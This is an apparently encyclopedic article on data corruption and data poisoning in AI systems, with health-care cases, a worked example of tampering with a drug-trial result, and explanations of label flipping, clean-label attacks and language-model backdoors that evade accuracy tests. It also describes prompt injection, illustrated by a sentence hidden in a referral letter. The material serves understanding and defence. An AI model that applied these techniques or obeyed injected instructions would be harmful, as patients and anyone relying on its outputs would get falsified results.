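# Data poisoning and data corruption in AI systems, and their consequences for research and critical infrastructure

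## Data integrity and the data an AI system depends on

Data integrity means that data are correct, complete and free of unauthorized changes. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on it both during training and in use. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with internal numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the function fits a large set of examples, called the training data. The trained model then applies the weights to new data, such as an X-ray, a sensor reading or a typed question. False data at either stage can make the system produce wrong results without stopping it, because the calculations run whether or not the data are correct.

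Data corruption is any change or defect, accidental or deliberate, that makes data false or unusable. Data poisoning is a narrower term for deliberately adding or altering data that an AI system learns from in order to change its behaviour. Researchers described the first poisoning attacks in 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and attacks on spam filters in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

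### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims, and the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* gives their definitions under US law on electronic patient records. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed it "in an unauthorized manner". Availability means that an authorised person can access and use it on demand.

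All three kinds of breach have affected medical records. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reported that hackers used an employee's credentials to enter a medical transcription company's systems and copy unencrypted patient files, exposing the data of more than 13 million people. This was a failure of confidentiality; copying a file does not change the original.

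In an older case, data integrity failed when a nurse at the US Department of Veterans Affairs falsified a veteran's computer record. The veteran went without appropriate treatment and later died, and the nurse then altered more records to hide the first change, according to Dark Reading's *Former Department of Veterans Affairs nurse sentenced to 60 months in prison*. Availability failed in November 2026, when doctors at a hospital in Guadeloupe went back to pen and paper and postponed operations after an attack that apparently used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

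### Narrow and broad integrity

The legal wording covers integrity in the narrow sense, meaning that no one has tampered with the data in storage or in transit. In the broad sense, integrity also requires the data to be correct from collection, through every use and transformation, until deletion, so honest mistakes can violate it as well as malicious changes.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued for the broad sense of integrity in *The Age of Integrity*, a 2025 post on his blog Schneier on Security, by analogy with privacy. A website that leaves personal data exposed has committed a privacy breach even if no stranger ever looked. Likewise, a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has an integrity breach "even if no one deliberately manipulated that data". Taken literally, this definition would put nearly every large database in breach, since no hospital, for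 example, can vouch for each entry in its records. A more workable definition would depend on whether the operator has any means of noticing that data have gone wrong.

The VA had no such means during its move to a new electronic health record. Its inspector general (VA OIG) found that a coding error in the new software had sent inaccurate medication and allergy information to sites still using the old system. Staff at one of those sites discovered the fault in March 2023, when they noticed a wrong medication order while prescribing for a patient who had been treated at a site using the new system. The supplier, Oracle, patched the software the following month, but according to The Hospitalist, the patch did not correct the wrong codes stored since October 2020.

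By September 2023, about 250,000 veterans had medication orders or allergies on file in the new system and might not have known that visiting a site on the old system carried a risk. FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says* reported that neither Oracle nor the VA office in charge had tested whether the data were still accurate after transmission. No attacker was involved, and one could argue that integrity held under the narrow definition because no unauthorised person touched the records. But a patient could still be harmed by a missing allergy warning, which is the better argument for the broad definition.

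### Where data enter a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital acquires a language model, adapts it to draft radiology reports, and gives it access to clinical guidelines. Data enter this system at five points, and the hospital controls only some of them.

The first is pretraining, in which a developer sets the model's weights using a very large amount of general data, much of it text from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for efficient training. That is more text than anyone can read or check. The hospital takes no part in this stage; in generative AI, according to the NIST catalogue, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application.

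The next stage is fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that adapts the model to its intended use. The hospital supplies its own X-rays, each paired with the radiologist's report, and may also have staff rate the model's drafts so that further training favours the better ones. Any errors in the hospital's archive that are included in these examples become part of the training data.

Once in service, a model receives live inputs, and much of this data is sent automatically. VA OIG (2025) describes an imaging machine that takes an X-ray and sends it through an interface, a connection between two devices or programs, to get information into the patient's record. A fault in such a connection can affect the model before anyone has looked at the image.

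The finished model also consults retrieval sources, which are documents or databases it searches when it answers, such as the hospital's dosing guidelines. The hospital can update the information the system uses by editing these sources, without retraining the model. A correction or a mistyped dose that a pharmacist enters in the morning can change the answers by the afternoon.

Finally, the model's output feeds back into its training data. Doctors edit and sign the model's drafts, the signed reports go into the archive, and a year later the hospital fine-tunes the next version on that archive, including any mistakes the doctors missed.

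These points differ in how long a false item affects the system's answers. A bad live input spoils the answers for one patient, while a bad guideline spoils every answer that draws on it until somebody fixes the document. A bad training example changes the model's weights, and deleting the original file does not undo that change. To remove its influence exactly, the developer has to retrain the model from the beginning or from a copy saved before the example was used.

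### Errors, fabrications and attacks

Much of what goes wrong with data involves no attack on AI. An honest error is a false entry made in good faith, such as a misread scan. Accidental corruption occurs when a fault in software, storage or transmission makes a correct entry wrong, as happened at the VA. Fabrication is knowingly inventing or falsifying data. A Texas rheumatologist received ten years in prison after diagnosing patients with chronic illnesses they did not have and billing for tests and treatments they did not need; the false claims came to more than $118 million, according to *Texas doctor who falsely diagnosed patients as part of insurance fraud scheme* (2025). The doctor wanted the insurers' money and had no interest in any model, but a model trained on those charts would learn the false diagnoses along with the true ones. The case also shows a weakness in the word "unauthorised",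 because physicians are entitled to write diagnoses in charts.

Unlike fabrication, data poisoning is meant to change how a model behaves. The attacker does this by inserting or modifying examples in the data used to train the model.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that it still resembles the original but produces the output the attacker wants. Schneier gives the example of small stickers that cause a driving system to misidentify road signs. The hospital equivalent would be a change to an image's pixels too faint for any radiologist to see. Because the attack doesn't affect training or change the model's weights, the model processes the next unaltered image as well as before.

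Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the documents it is supposed to read in a single stream of text. A sentence hidden in a referral letter can therefore function as an instruction, for example to leave a finding out of the summary. The attack is direct if the person using the system types the instruction, and indirect if a third party plants it in a document or web page, in which case the user is often the victim.

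Vassilev and colleagues organize these attacks into one taxonomy, which first divides systems into predictive AI, which outputs a category or a number, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each group, they sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker who controls training data can poison it, while control over inputs allows evasion and control over outside documents allows indirect prompt injection. The taxonomy expressly excludes flaws that cause inaccuracy without an adversary, such as honest errors and accidental corruption. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a hospital that used it as a complete list of data problems would overlook problems like those at the VA.

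Usage varies, and some of the variation is confusing:

- NIST's goals for attackers follow the three security aims, but with "privacy" where most security writing has "confidentiality", and with a fourth goal for generative systems: getting around the limits that the owner has placed on their use.
- An "integrity violation" in the NIST sense is a system forced to produce what the attacker wants. That describes the system's behaviour, whereas the health-record rule is about the state of the data. Poisoning that merely ruins a model's performance for everyone counts as an attack on availability.
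- Planting false documents in a retrieval source goes by the name "knowledge base poisoning", although the model learns nothing from them and its weights do not change. NIST files it under indirect prompt injection. A planted page that simply states a wrong dose contains no instruction, so neither label fits well.
- "Adversarial" covers every attack in the NIST catalogue. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey of models that handle images and sound as well as text, keep "adversarial attacks" for evasion alone. They list poisoning separately, and treat hallucination, a model's confident statement of something false, as mainly a problem of reliability.

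### Three hard cases

An X-ray of healthy lungs may be labeled "pneumonia" for different reasons. If the radiologist misread it, the label is an honest error. If software attached another patient's report, it is accidental corruption. If a doctor invented the illness to bill for treatment, it is fabrication. If someone changed the label so that a model would learn to see pneumonia where there is none, it is a kind of poisoning known as label flipping. The image and label could be identical in all four cases, and training on them would then change the model's weights in the same way. The cases differ in cause and motive, which nobody can determine from the file alone. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the data's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who collected them and how, and what anyone has done to them since.

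A satirical web page is harder to classify. Suppose a comic site announces that surgeons have replaced anaesthesia with a firm handshake, and a developer's software copies the page exactly into a pretraining collection. No one tampered with the page, and the writer meant to amuse readers, who could see that the site was satirical. Fabrication, in the sense of deceit, therefore seems the wrong word, and poisoning is certainly wrong. But the copy does not include the context that marked the page as satire. The text is an accurate record of what the site published but a false statement about surgery, so even the broad sense of integrity can be applied only once the purpose of the data is specified. In a collection meant to teach medical facts, the page is accidental corruption. It would be poison if the writer had posted the same words in the hope that a model would learn to repeat them.

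In the third case, a model trains on another model's output. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, when natural data are scarce or expensive, and sometimes unknowingly, because so much text on the web now comes from AI. Each item may be true, but the collection can still be defective because it is incomplete.

Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare events appear less often in a model's output, so each generation trained on the previous one's output reproduces them less often, until only the most common patterns remain. How alarming this is depends partly on the definition, because the term covers both a model becoming useless and a much milder effect. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of the milder effect, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt the improvement that more data would normally bring.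 The standard remedy is real data. In simulations in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a generator of the type used for images, trained on simple artificial data, stayed stable when 90% of each round's training data were fresh and real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) agrees that enough human data prevents collapse, but calculates that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. Collapse therefore looks avoidable for a developer who can still tell human data from synthetic. The hospital that fine-tunes on its own archive can tell them apart only if it marked which reports the model drafted.

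## How corrupting data differs from stealing it

Data theft is the copying or taking of data without permission. Anyone who works from the original afterwards still gets the same answers. Corruption changes those answers, and it can happen without any data leaving the organisation.

### The Washtenaw County Jail case

In 2017 Konrads Voits both stole and corrupted data held by the government of Washtenaw County, Michigan. He used emails and phone calls to trick county employees into giving him control of part of the county's computer network. He took the names, addresses and passwords of current and former employees, and he altered the electronic record of at least one jail inmate to get the inmate released early, according to *Ypsilanti Man Sentenced in Computer Intrusion Case*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan. The theft affected more than 1,600 people, and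 the intrusion cost the county over $235,000, according to Government Technology's *Washtenaw County, Mich., Hacker Sentenced to 7 Years*.

A sheriff's employee discovered the false release date by checking the records by hand. Beshar and Mahairas (2019), in *To Protect Against Cyber Attacks, Companies Need to Address Data Manipulation*, add that the proof was in paper files. Nobody left the jail early, and the county restored the altered record, according to Silicon UK's *Michigan Jail Hacker Sentenced To Seven Years In Prison*. The theft did more lasting harm in this case, because the county could issue new passwords but could not recall the stolen names and addresses. Its risk manager described victims living with "the uncertainty of not knowing whether their identity has been stolen".

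Theft mostly harms the people the data describe or the owner of a secret, while corruption harms whoever relies on the data. Those people may appear nowhere in the file, like the residents of a county that releases a prisoner too soon because of a corrupted record. Sometimes the person harmed is also the one the data describe. Schneier on Security gives the example of a murderer who deletes an allergy from the victim's medical record.

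Stolen data can usually be sold. *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (Clapper, 2015), a written statement to Congress by James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, describes online markets for stolen identities and financial data. An altered record seldom has a buyer, since it is useful mainly to someone who cares about one particular decision, such as Voits, whose friend was in the jail, or a company with a rival's drug on trial. This is probably one reason theft is more common, though it applies less to states, which may want an adversary's decisions to go wrong in general.

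### Why encryption is not enough

Keeping intruders out protects against both theft and corruption, but once an intruder is inside, the two threats require different defences. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them, but it does not stop anyone from deleting the scrambled file or replacing it with an older version. With some encryption methods, an attacker can also change the scrambled text so that it unscrambles to something false, without learning what it said. To detect altered data, a system can attach a tag, a short code calculated from the data with a secret key, which no longer matches if the data change. US rules for electronic health records treat the two protections as separate safeguards. The checklist printed with *§ 164.402 Definitions* (US Government Publishing Office, 2020) has one line for "Integrity Controls" and another for "Encryption".

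The tag has its own blind spot. It stays valid on a stolen copy, so it does nothing against theft.

Neither encryption nor an integrity tag helps much when the intruder works through a legitimate account, because the system then decrypts the file, accepts the edit and calculates a new tag. AAPC's *When Ransomware Attacks, Here's What You Must Do* gives two examples from US government guidance. Full-disk encryption protects the files on a laptop that is lost while switched off. But if the owner logs in and clicks a link that installs ransomware, the ransomware can access those files.

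### A drug trial, copied and altered

In an invented trial, 500 patients take a drug and 500 take a placebo, a dummy treatment. By the end, 100 placebo patients (20%) and 70 drug patients (14%) have had a bad outcome, such as a heart attack. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance. Across both groups, 17% of patients had a bad outcome, so the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.024. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by this standard error gives a z of about 2.5. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one trial in a hundred (p about 0.01). The trial has therefore succeeded by the usual convention, which requires p below 0.05.

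A thief who copies the drug trial's data file may expose the patients' medical histories and tell a competitor the result early. But copying doesn't change the data, so the analysis still gives a z-score of 2.5, and the conclusion that the drug works still holds.

Suppose someone changes 15 records in the drug arm, 1.5% of all the records, from a good outcome to a bad one. The drug arm now has 85 bad outcomes, a rate of 17% against 20% in the other arm, so z drops to about 1.2 and p rises to about 0.2. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 2 percentage points of harm to 8 of benefit. That range includes the original benefit of 6 points, so the altered data do not show that the drug is useless. But the benefit is no longer statistically detectable, and a company could reasonably drop the drug.

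Seven changes, rather than fifteen, would be enough to push p just over 0.05. Inventing a benefit takes more changes than hiding one. If the drug did nothing and both arms had 100 bad outcomes, the saboteur would have to turn 24 of the drug arm's bad outcomes into good ones to get p under 0.05. The original result was also easy to overturn because it was fairly close to the 0.05 threshold. If only 40 patients on the drug had done badly, the same 15 changes would have left z near 3.9 and the conclusion intact.

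The effect on a trial's result depends heavily on which records change. If a software fault reversed the outcomes of 15 patients picked at random from both arms, the z-statistic would on average still be about 2.4. To target the right records, the saboteur has to know who received the drug, and many trials keep that list separate from the outcomes until the analysis.

The change can't be detected from the altered file alone, because 17% against 20% is an ordinary result. The evidence is in the notes kept by the hospitals that treated the patients. An auditor who compared 100 randomly chosen records with those notes would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15 altered records.

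### The warnings of 2015

US intelligence officials did much to spread the idea that altered data might be worse than stolen data. In his statement of 10 September 2015 to the House intelligence committee, Clapper wrote that public discussion of cyber threats had mostly concerned confidentiality and availability, but that in future there might be more operations that change information "in order to compromise its integrity (i.e., accuracy and reliability)". Officials, executives and investors would make poor decisions, he wrote, if they could not trust the information they received. The same passage had appeared that February in the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. Just Security's *Cybersecurity U.S. Intelligence Community’s 2015 Worldwide Threat Assessment* interpreted it as an attempt to shift public debate.

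Admiral Michael Rogers, who directed the National Security Agency, testified alongside Clapper in September and singled out "the use of cyber for manipulative, destructive purposes" as a rising threat, according to Defense One's *The Next Wave of Cyberattacks Won’t Steal Data — They’ll Change It* (2015). Rogers returned to the subject several times, including before the Senate Armed Services Committee while discussing the theft of health and personnel records, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Big Data, Big Target* reported. Just after the French presidential election of 2017, members of Congress asked him for a worst case, and his answer included "data manipulation on a massive scale," according to Fox News' *NSA chief Rogers testifies on China, Russia cyber operations*.

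These were forecasts, and Clapper's was a cautious one. His statement lists no incidents under the heading of integrity, though it gives figures for theft: 21.5 million records from the Office of Personnel Management (the US government's personnel agency), 56 million payment cards from the retailer Home Depot, and data on 4.5 million people from a hospital company. The closest it comes to a case of corruption is a report, attributed to private security experts, that Russian hackers slipped malicious software into downloads from at least three makers of industrial control systems, which is tampering with software more than with data. Clapper also called the likelihood of a catastrophic attack from any particular actor "remote at this time". He added that tampering succeeds only if it gets past the checks an institution already has, such as the monitoring and clearing of trades in financial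 markets, a condition that later retellings tend to leave out.

### Is corruption the graver threat?

By 2016 the claim had reached the trade press, where CIO Insight's *What’s Worse Than Stolen Data?* (2016) answered its own title with "Altered Data". Beshar, a lawyer at the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, and Mahairas, an FBI official, made a fuller case three years later. Put together, the argument has three premises:

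1. Corruption is harder to notice than theft.
2. False data spread into later decisions, while a stolen copy leaves those decisions alone.
3. Once people learn of tampering, they stop trusting even the records that nobody touched.

The conclusion is that corruption does more damage.

Corruption is harder to notice than theft when there is no independent record to check the data against. This is the case for data with a single source, or with many copies that all update from one another. The coding fault in the VA's health records went unnoticed for more than two years. If the jail's paper file had been a fresh printout of its database, it would have shown the same false release date. Corruption is not harder to notice in a jail that keeps separate paper files or a trial whose auditors visit the hospitals, because a false entry stays in the data and can be compared with the other record. Copying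 a file leaves it unchanged, so organisations discover theft from network logs, or when the thief sells the data or asks for money.

The trial is the best case for the premise that corrupted data spreads harm into later decisions. A false negative result could keep a useful drug from every future patient with the disease, though none of them were in the file. Errors spread further in an AI system, because false training examples still affect it after they are deleted. Beshar and Mahairas give the example of the stock market, where automated programs trade on incoming data and false inputs could set off a crash. But Clapper's examples of existing checks also come from the market. How far an error spreads depends on how many decisions rely on it alone. A release date governs one decision, and a drug's approval normally depends on more than one study.

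Data theft can also lead to data corruption. Clapper noted that stolen medical records are used to commit identity theft and healthcare fraud. If someone obtains treatment under another person's name, the impostor's diagnoses can end up in the victim's chart.

**Loss of trust in untouched records.** In a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, covered by Government Technology, Rogers imagined attackers manipulating data until "suddenly we can't believe what we're seeing". Such doubt is reasonable because, if the trial's sponsor learns only that someone altered some of the 1,000 records, each of the 985 good ones is suspect until somebody checks it. A reliable log of which entries changed and when would reduce the doubt, and an audit could end it. These warnings do not measure the loss of trust or compare it with the loss caused by theft. For example, a patient whose clinic has leaked a psychiatric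 diagnosis may well tell the next doctor less.

The three premises omit permanence, so someone could accept all three and still reject the conclusion. An organisation can restore a corrupted record from a good earlier copy, but nobody can recall a stolen genome, and its owner cannot get a new one. Relatives share parts of the genome, so the theft also exposes people who never gave a sample. A stolen date of birth or medical history cannot be recalled or replaced either, though the problem is less stark. Corruption can also be hard to recover from. Schneier points to familiar tools such as the undo button and the reboot, which return a computer to a known good state, but he still counts recovery from an integrity breach among the open research problems. Restoring data also cannot reverse harm that the corruption has already caused, such as a patient taking the wrong drug.

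Theft is documented far more often than corruption, and a risk manager with a fixed budget has to weigh frequency as well as severity. The difference arises partly because thieves often reveal themselves by selling what they took, while successful tampering stays hidden, and partly because legislators wrote many reporting rules around the disclosure of data. Deliberate falsification does occur, as shown by fast16, sabotage software that altered calculations. But the number of undetected cases is unknown, and a lack of reports is not evidence that there are many.

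The claim that corrupting data is worse than stealing it is most convincing for data that guide medical treatment or control machinery and can't be checked against an independent record. It looks wrong for genomes and identities, and the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

### Mixed cases

Ransomware is hard to classify as either corruption or theft. It changes the stored form of every file it encrypts, but its purpose is to make the files unavailable, and the victim knows at once. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A single attack can therefore breach confidentiality, integrity and availability together. European regulators expressly recognize this possibility in guidance reposted on Issuu. Restoring the files from backups does not retrieve the stolen copies. Beshar and Mahairas describe a worse variant in which an intruder replaces all of a bank's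 customer records with altered ones. The bank's systems would keep running, and to recover the records it would need a backup made before the change but recent enough to be useful.

Stealing data can also help an attacker prepare to tamper with it. The saboteur in the trial example needs to know who took the drug, how many patients did badly, and how close the result is to the threshold, all of which is in the stolen file. Seven well-chosen changes are enough with that information, whereas random changes do little. An organisation that discovers a theft therefore has reason to check whether its own copy is still correct, especially if the intruder had permission to write to the files as well as read them.

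Without altering any data, a thief could publish a few pages of the trial file to prove possession of it, then announce that some of the records in the sponsor's copy are false. To disprove this, the sponsor would have to check its records against the hospitals' own. If seven records were false, an auditor would have to compare about 350 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Until the sponsor has done this, no regulator should accept the data, even though it is good. The sponsor could settle the question much faster with a log that the intruder could not have edited.

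### What breach-notification rules cover

Breach-reporting laws differ on whether a change to data counts as a breach. The US rule for health information defines a breach as the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected information in a way the privacy rules do not permit, where this compromises its security or privacy (eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* has the current text). The list omits alteration, but the rule catches many alterations indirectly because an outsider who changes a chart will normally have gained access to it. The rule presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. The organisation must weigh four factors, which are what kind of information was involved, who obtained it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. None of these factors covers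 whether the data are still correct. The duty to notify also applies only to "unsecured" information, which the rule defines by whether an unauthorised person could read or use it. An organisation might therefore not have to notify anyone if an attacker damaged properly encrypted records without reading them.

HHS guidance from 2016 narrows the gap. It presumes a breach when ransomware encrypts files, which it treats as "acquired" because the attacker has taken control of them (quoted in *New HHS guidance on ransomware and HIPAA* (2016)). It also suggests that organisations consider whether there is a high risk to the integrity or availability of the data, which "may indicate compromise", according to JD Supra's *OCR Updates Ransomware Guidance*. This advice concerns how to assess a breach and does not change the definition. California's general breach law mentions "integrity", but the text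 on FindLaw requires an "unauthorized acquisition" of data. An intruder who changed a record without taking anything would seem to fall outside the law.

European law explicitly covers the alteration of data. *Personal data breaches*, a page from the European Data Protection Board, defines such a breach as a security incident that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. The board's guidelines, in a copy on Issuu, make an "integrity breach" a separate category. The VA's coding fault, which involved no intruder, would probably have counted as an integrity breach in Europe, but it is hard to find in it the access or disclosure that the US text forbids. Organisations must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. In practice, the concern with theft persists.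 According to JD Supra's summary of the board's worked examples, every breach serious enough to require telling the affected people also involved a risk of identity theft.

The European Commission has proposed raising the reporting threshold, so that an organisation would have to report a breach to the authority only if it is likely to cause a "high risk", and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). Member states announced their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament still depended on its members agreeing a position of their own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A higher threshold might suit theft better than alteration, because an organisation can count the people whose data a thief took, but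 may not know how dangerous a false entry is until it has traced who used that entry.

All these laws concern information about people. They don't cover readings from a water pump or most of the scientific data a model might train on. A pending US rule for critical infrastructure would partly fill this gap. Its proposed definition of a reportable incident includes a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability", as quoted in Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Covered organisations would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA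 Mandate Waits* (2026).

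## How poisoned training data changes a model

In the drug trial, altering 15 of the 1,000 records could change the result because it was an average over all of them. Training data affect a model in a similar way, because its weights are the numbers that best fit all the data, and a false example counts towards the fit as much as a true one.

### Training and poisoning as formulas

Let D be a collection of n training examples. Each pairs an input x, such as an X-ray, with a label y, the output the model should give, such as "pneumonia". A model with weights w turns x into its own output f(x, w), and a loss function ℓ measures how far that output is from y. The average error is

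E(w, D) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ, w), yₙ)]

Training searches for the weights ŵ(D) that make E as small as possible. For a large network, the search is approximate. The computer takes a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error on them, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch. The formula is the same whether a label is true or false.

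An attacker contributes a limited set P of poisoned examples, and the developer unknowingly trains on D and P together. The attacker's problem is then to

choose P, with at most k examples, so that G(ŵ(D ∪ P)) is as large as possible

where D ∪ P is the combined collection and G is a score for whatever the attacker wants, such as the number of tumours the finished model misses. Mathematicians call this a two-level problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker controls P but not the weights, and G depends on how the finished model handles other cases. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, set out a problem of this form for an older type of classifier, which draws a boundary between two classes. For large networks it is very expensive to solve, since a full test of each candidate P means training the model again. Researchers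 who poison language models mostly write the false documents by judgement, train on them and measure what happens.

### A worked example

A model might sort patients into class A or class B by a single blood measurement. It has one weight for each class, and its loss is the squared distance between a patient's measurement and the weight for that patient's class. The average loss is smallest when each weight is the mean of its class. The model assigns a new patient to the class with the nearer mean, so the boundary lies halfway between the two means. If ten training values in class A have a mean of 2 and ten in class B have a mean of 6, the boundary is at 4.

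Now someone adds two values of 14 with the label A. The sum of the class A values rises from 20 to 48 and their number from ten to twelve, so their mean is now 4 and the boundary moves to 5. The model now classifies every B case between 4 and 5 as A. If the ten B values are 4.5, 4.8, 5.5, 5.7, 6, 6, 6.3, 6.5, 7.2 and 7.5, it misclassifies the first two, although all twenty original examples are still in the collection with their correct labels.

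The model also gets the poisoned examples wrong. A value of 14 is closer to 6 than to 4, so the model would put it in class B regardless of its label. This doesn't matter to the attacker, who wanted errors on other patients.

Limits on P can reduce the errors that poisoning causes. If the clinic's software rejected any value above 10, two false values of 10 would move the boundary only to about 4.7, and the model would misclassify one B patient instead of two.

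### What the attacker is after

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning into three kinds by the attacker's aim. The kinds differ in how they affect the results of an ordinary accuracy test, in which the developer runs the model on examples kept out of training and counts the right answers.

| Kind of poisoning | Aim | Result of an ordinary accuracy test |
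|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | As many errors as possible, on any cases | Accuracy falls |
| Targeted | Errors on particular cases | Little or no change, unless the test includes enough of those cases |
| Backdoor | A chosen output whenever a trigger is present | Little or no change, because the test cases lack the trigger |

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's measured accuracy only if the test examples are clean. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of a poisoned dataset for testing, the test set will also contain false labels, and predictions that match them will be scored as correct.

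Targeted poisoning is hard to detect from a model's overall accuracy. If an attacker makes a model miss one patient's tumour, and that scan is among 10,000 test images, accuracy drops by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the attacker targets a whole group of people, testers can find the damage by scoring that group separately, but only if they think to check.

A backdoor can also be a targeted attack. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small language models on data that included toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. The models' replies to that dialect became much more toxic, while replies to Standard American English changed comparatively little, so a test written entirely in Standard American English would miss the attack. Abbas and colleagues treat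 the dialect as a trigger, which makes the attack a backdoor. It is also a targeted attack on people who use the dialect, because they set off the trigger by writing as they normally do.

### Wrong labels and correct ones

The simplest way to poison a collection is label flipping. In the blood-test example, relabelling the two highest B values as A moves the boundary to about 4.3, too little to misclassify any B patients. The damage therefore depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Xiao and Eckert treated this choice as an optimisation problem, looking for the flips that would most increase a classifier's error.

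Biggio and colleagues also started from a flipped label but then altered the input. They trained a classifier on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. They then took an image of one digit, gave it the other's label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction increased the classifier's error. In their example runs, adding this one image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the flipped label did by itself. To measure the worst case, they assumed the attacker knew all the training data, which they called generally unrealistic.

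A person who looks at an example with a flipped label can see that the label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, however, a person would judge every label correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues. One version relies on how a neural network processes an image. The network converts the pixels into a list of numbers called features, then uses them to make its decision. Two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features.

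Suppose an attacker wants a model to miss the tumour in one particular scan. The attacker very slightly changes the pixels of a healthy lung scan so that the features the model extracts from it resemble those of the tumour scan. A radiologist who reviews the altered image sees healthy lungs and approves the label "healthy". In training, the model learns to treat images with those features as healthy, including the tumour scan. The attacker has to predict the features, which is easiest when the developer starts from a public pretrained network and fine-tunes only its final part.

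The idea doesn't transfer neatly to language models. In pretraining, nobody attaches labels, because the "label" for each stretch of text is the token that comes next. If a fluent paragraph claims that some compound cures cancer, an example from Abbas and colleagues, its only flaw is that the claim is false, and a reviewer would need medical knowledge to recognize that. People do supply labels when they rate a model's answers, and a malicious rater can flip them by marking the worse of two answers as the better.

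Training data can also mislead a model when everything in it is true. If someone withheld the two lowest B values from the blood-test data, the boundary would rise to about 4.2. Abbas and colleagues imagine a contributor to a legal model who withholds every document about one statute. The model would then mainly lack knowledge of that statute, rather than have false information about it. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers have hardly studied deletion, since almost all published attacks insert or replace data.

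### What changed after the early papers

Fendley and colleagues date the first poisoning of a deep neural network to 2017, when Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images so that a model would misread stop signs with a sticker. Such triggers have since become harder to spot. Li and colleagues list faint image patterns, single words, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers.

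In later papers, the attacker also needs less access. The attacker in the 2012 work knew the training data and the learning method, whereas the attacker in work on pretraining can publish text on the web but knows nothing about the model that will learn from it. Researchers used to measure the poison as a share of the training data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough across models of very different sizes. The planted output can now be a paragraph, or a command that the model runs on someone's computer, rather than only a wrong category.

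### Why a backdoored model behaves normally

Flipped labels can make training examples contradict one another. If a collection contains many similar X-rays of healthy lungs, some labeled "healthy" and others "pneumonia", no weights fit them all, and the resulting compromise makes the model less accurate. A backdoor avoids this contradiction because its trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so one set of weights can fit both the poisoned and the clean examples.

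For example, the blood-test model could have a second input, t, that is 0 for every real patient and 1 in the attacker's examples. The model then assigns a patient to class B when x + v × t is above 4, where v is a new weight. The attacker's examples have x values near 6, like typical B patients, but are labeled A. Training can fit them by setting v to −10, which turns a 6 into −4. Because t is 0 for every real patient and every case in an ordinary test, they all get the same answers as before.

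Experiments have found the same separation in networks with far more weights. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned language model with 6.9 billion weights on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. Some phrases that resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor at first, but further training on clean data soon made it more specific to the trigger itself. This makes a tester less likely to find the trigger by trying similar phrases.

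A fall in scores is not a reliable sign of poisoning either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned another model on a small poisoned dataset, its accuracy on a set of easy science questions dropped from 95% to 75%. Fine-tuning on a clean dataset of the same size lowered accuracy to 50%.

### Whether poisoning survives later training

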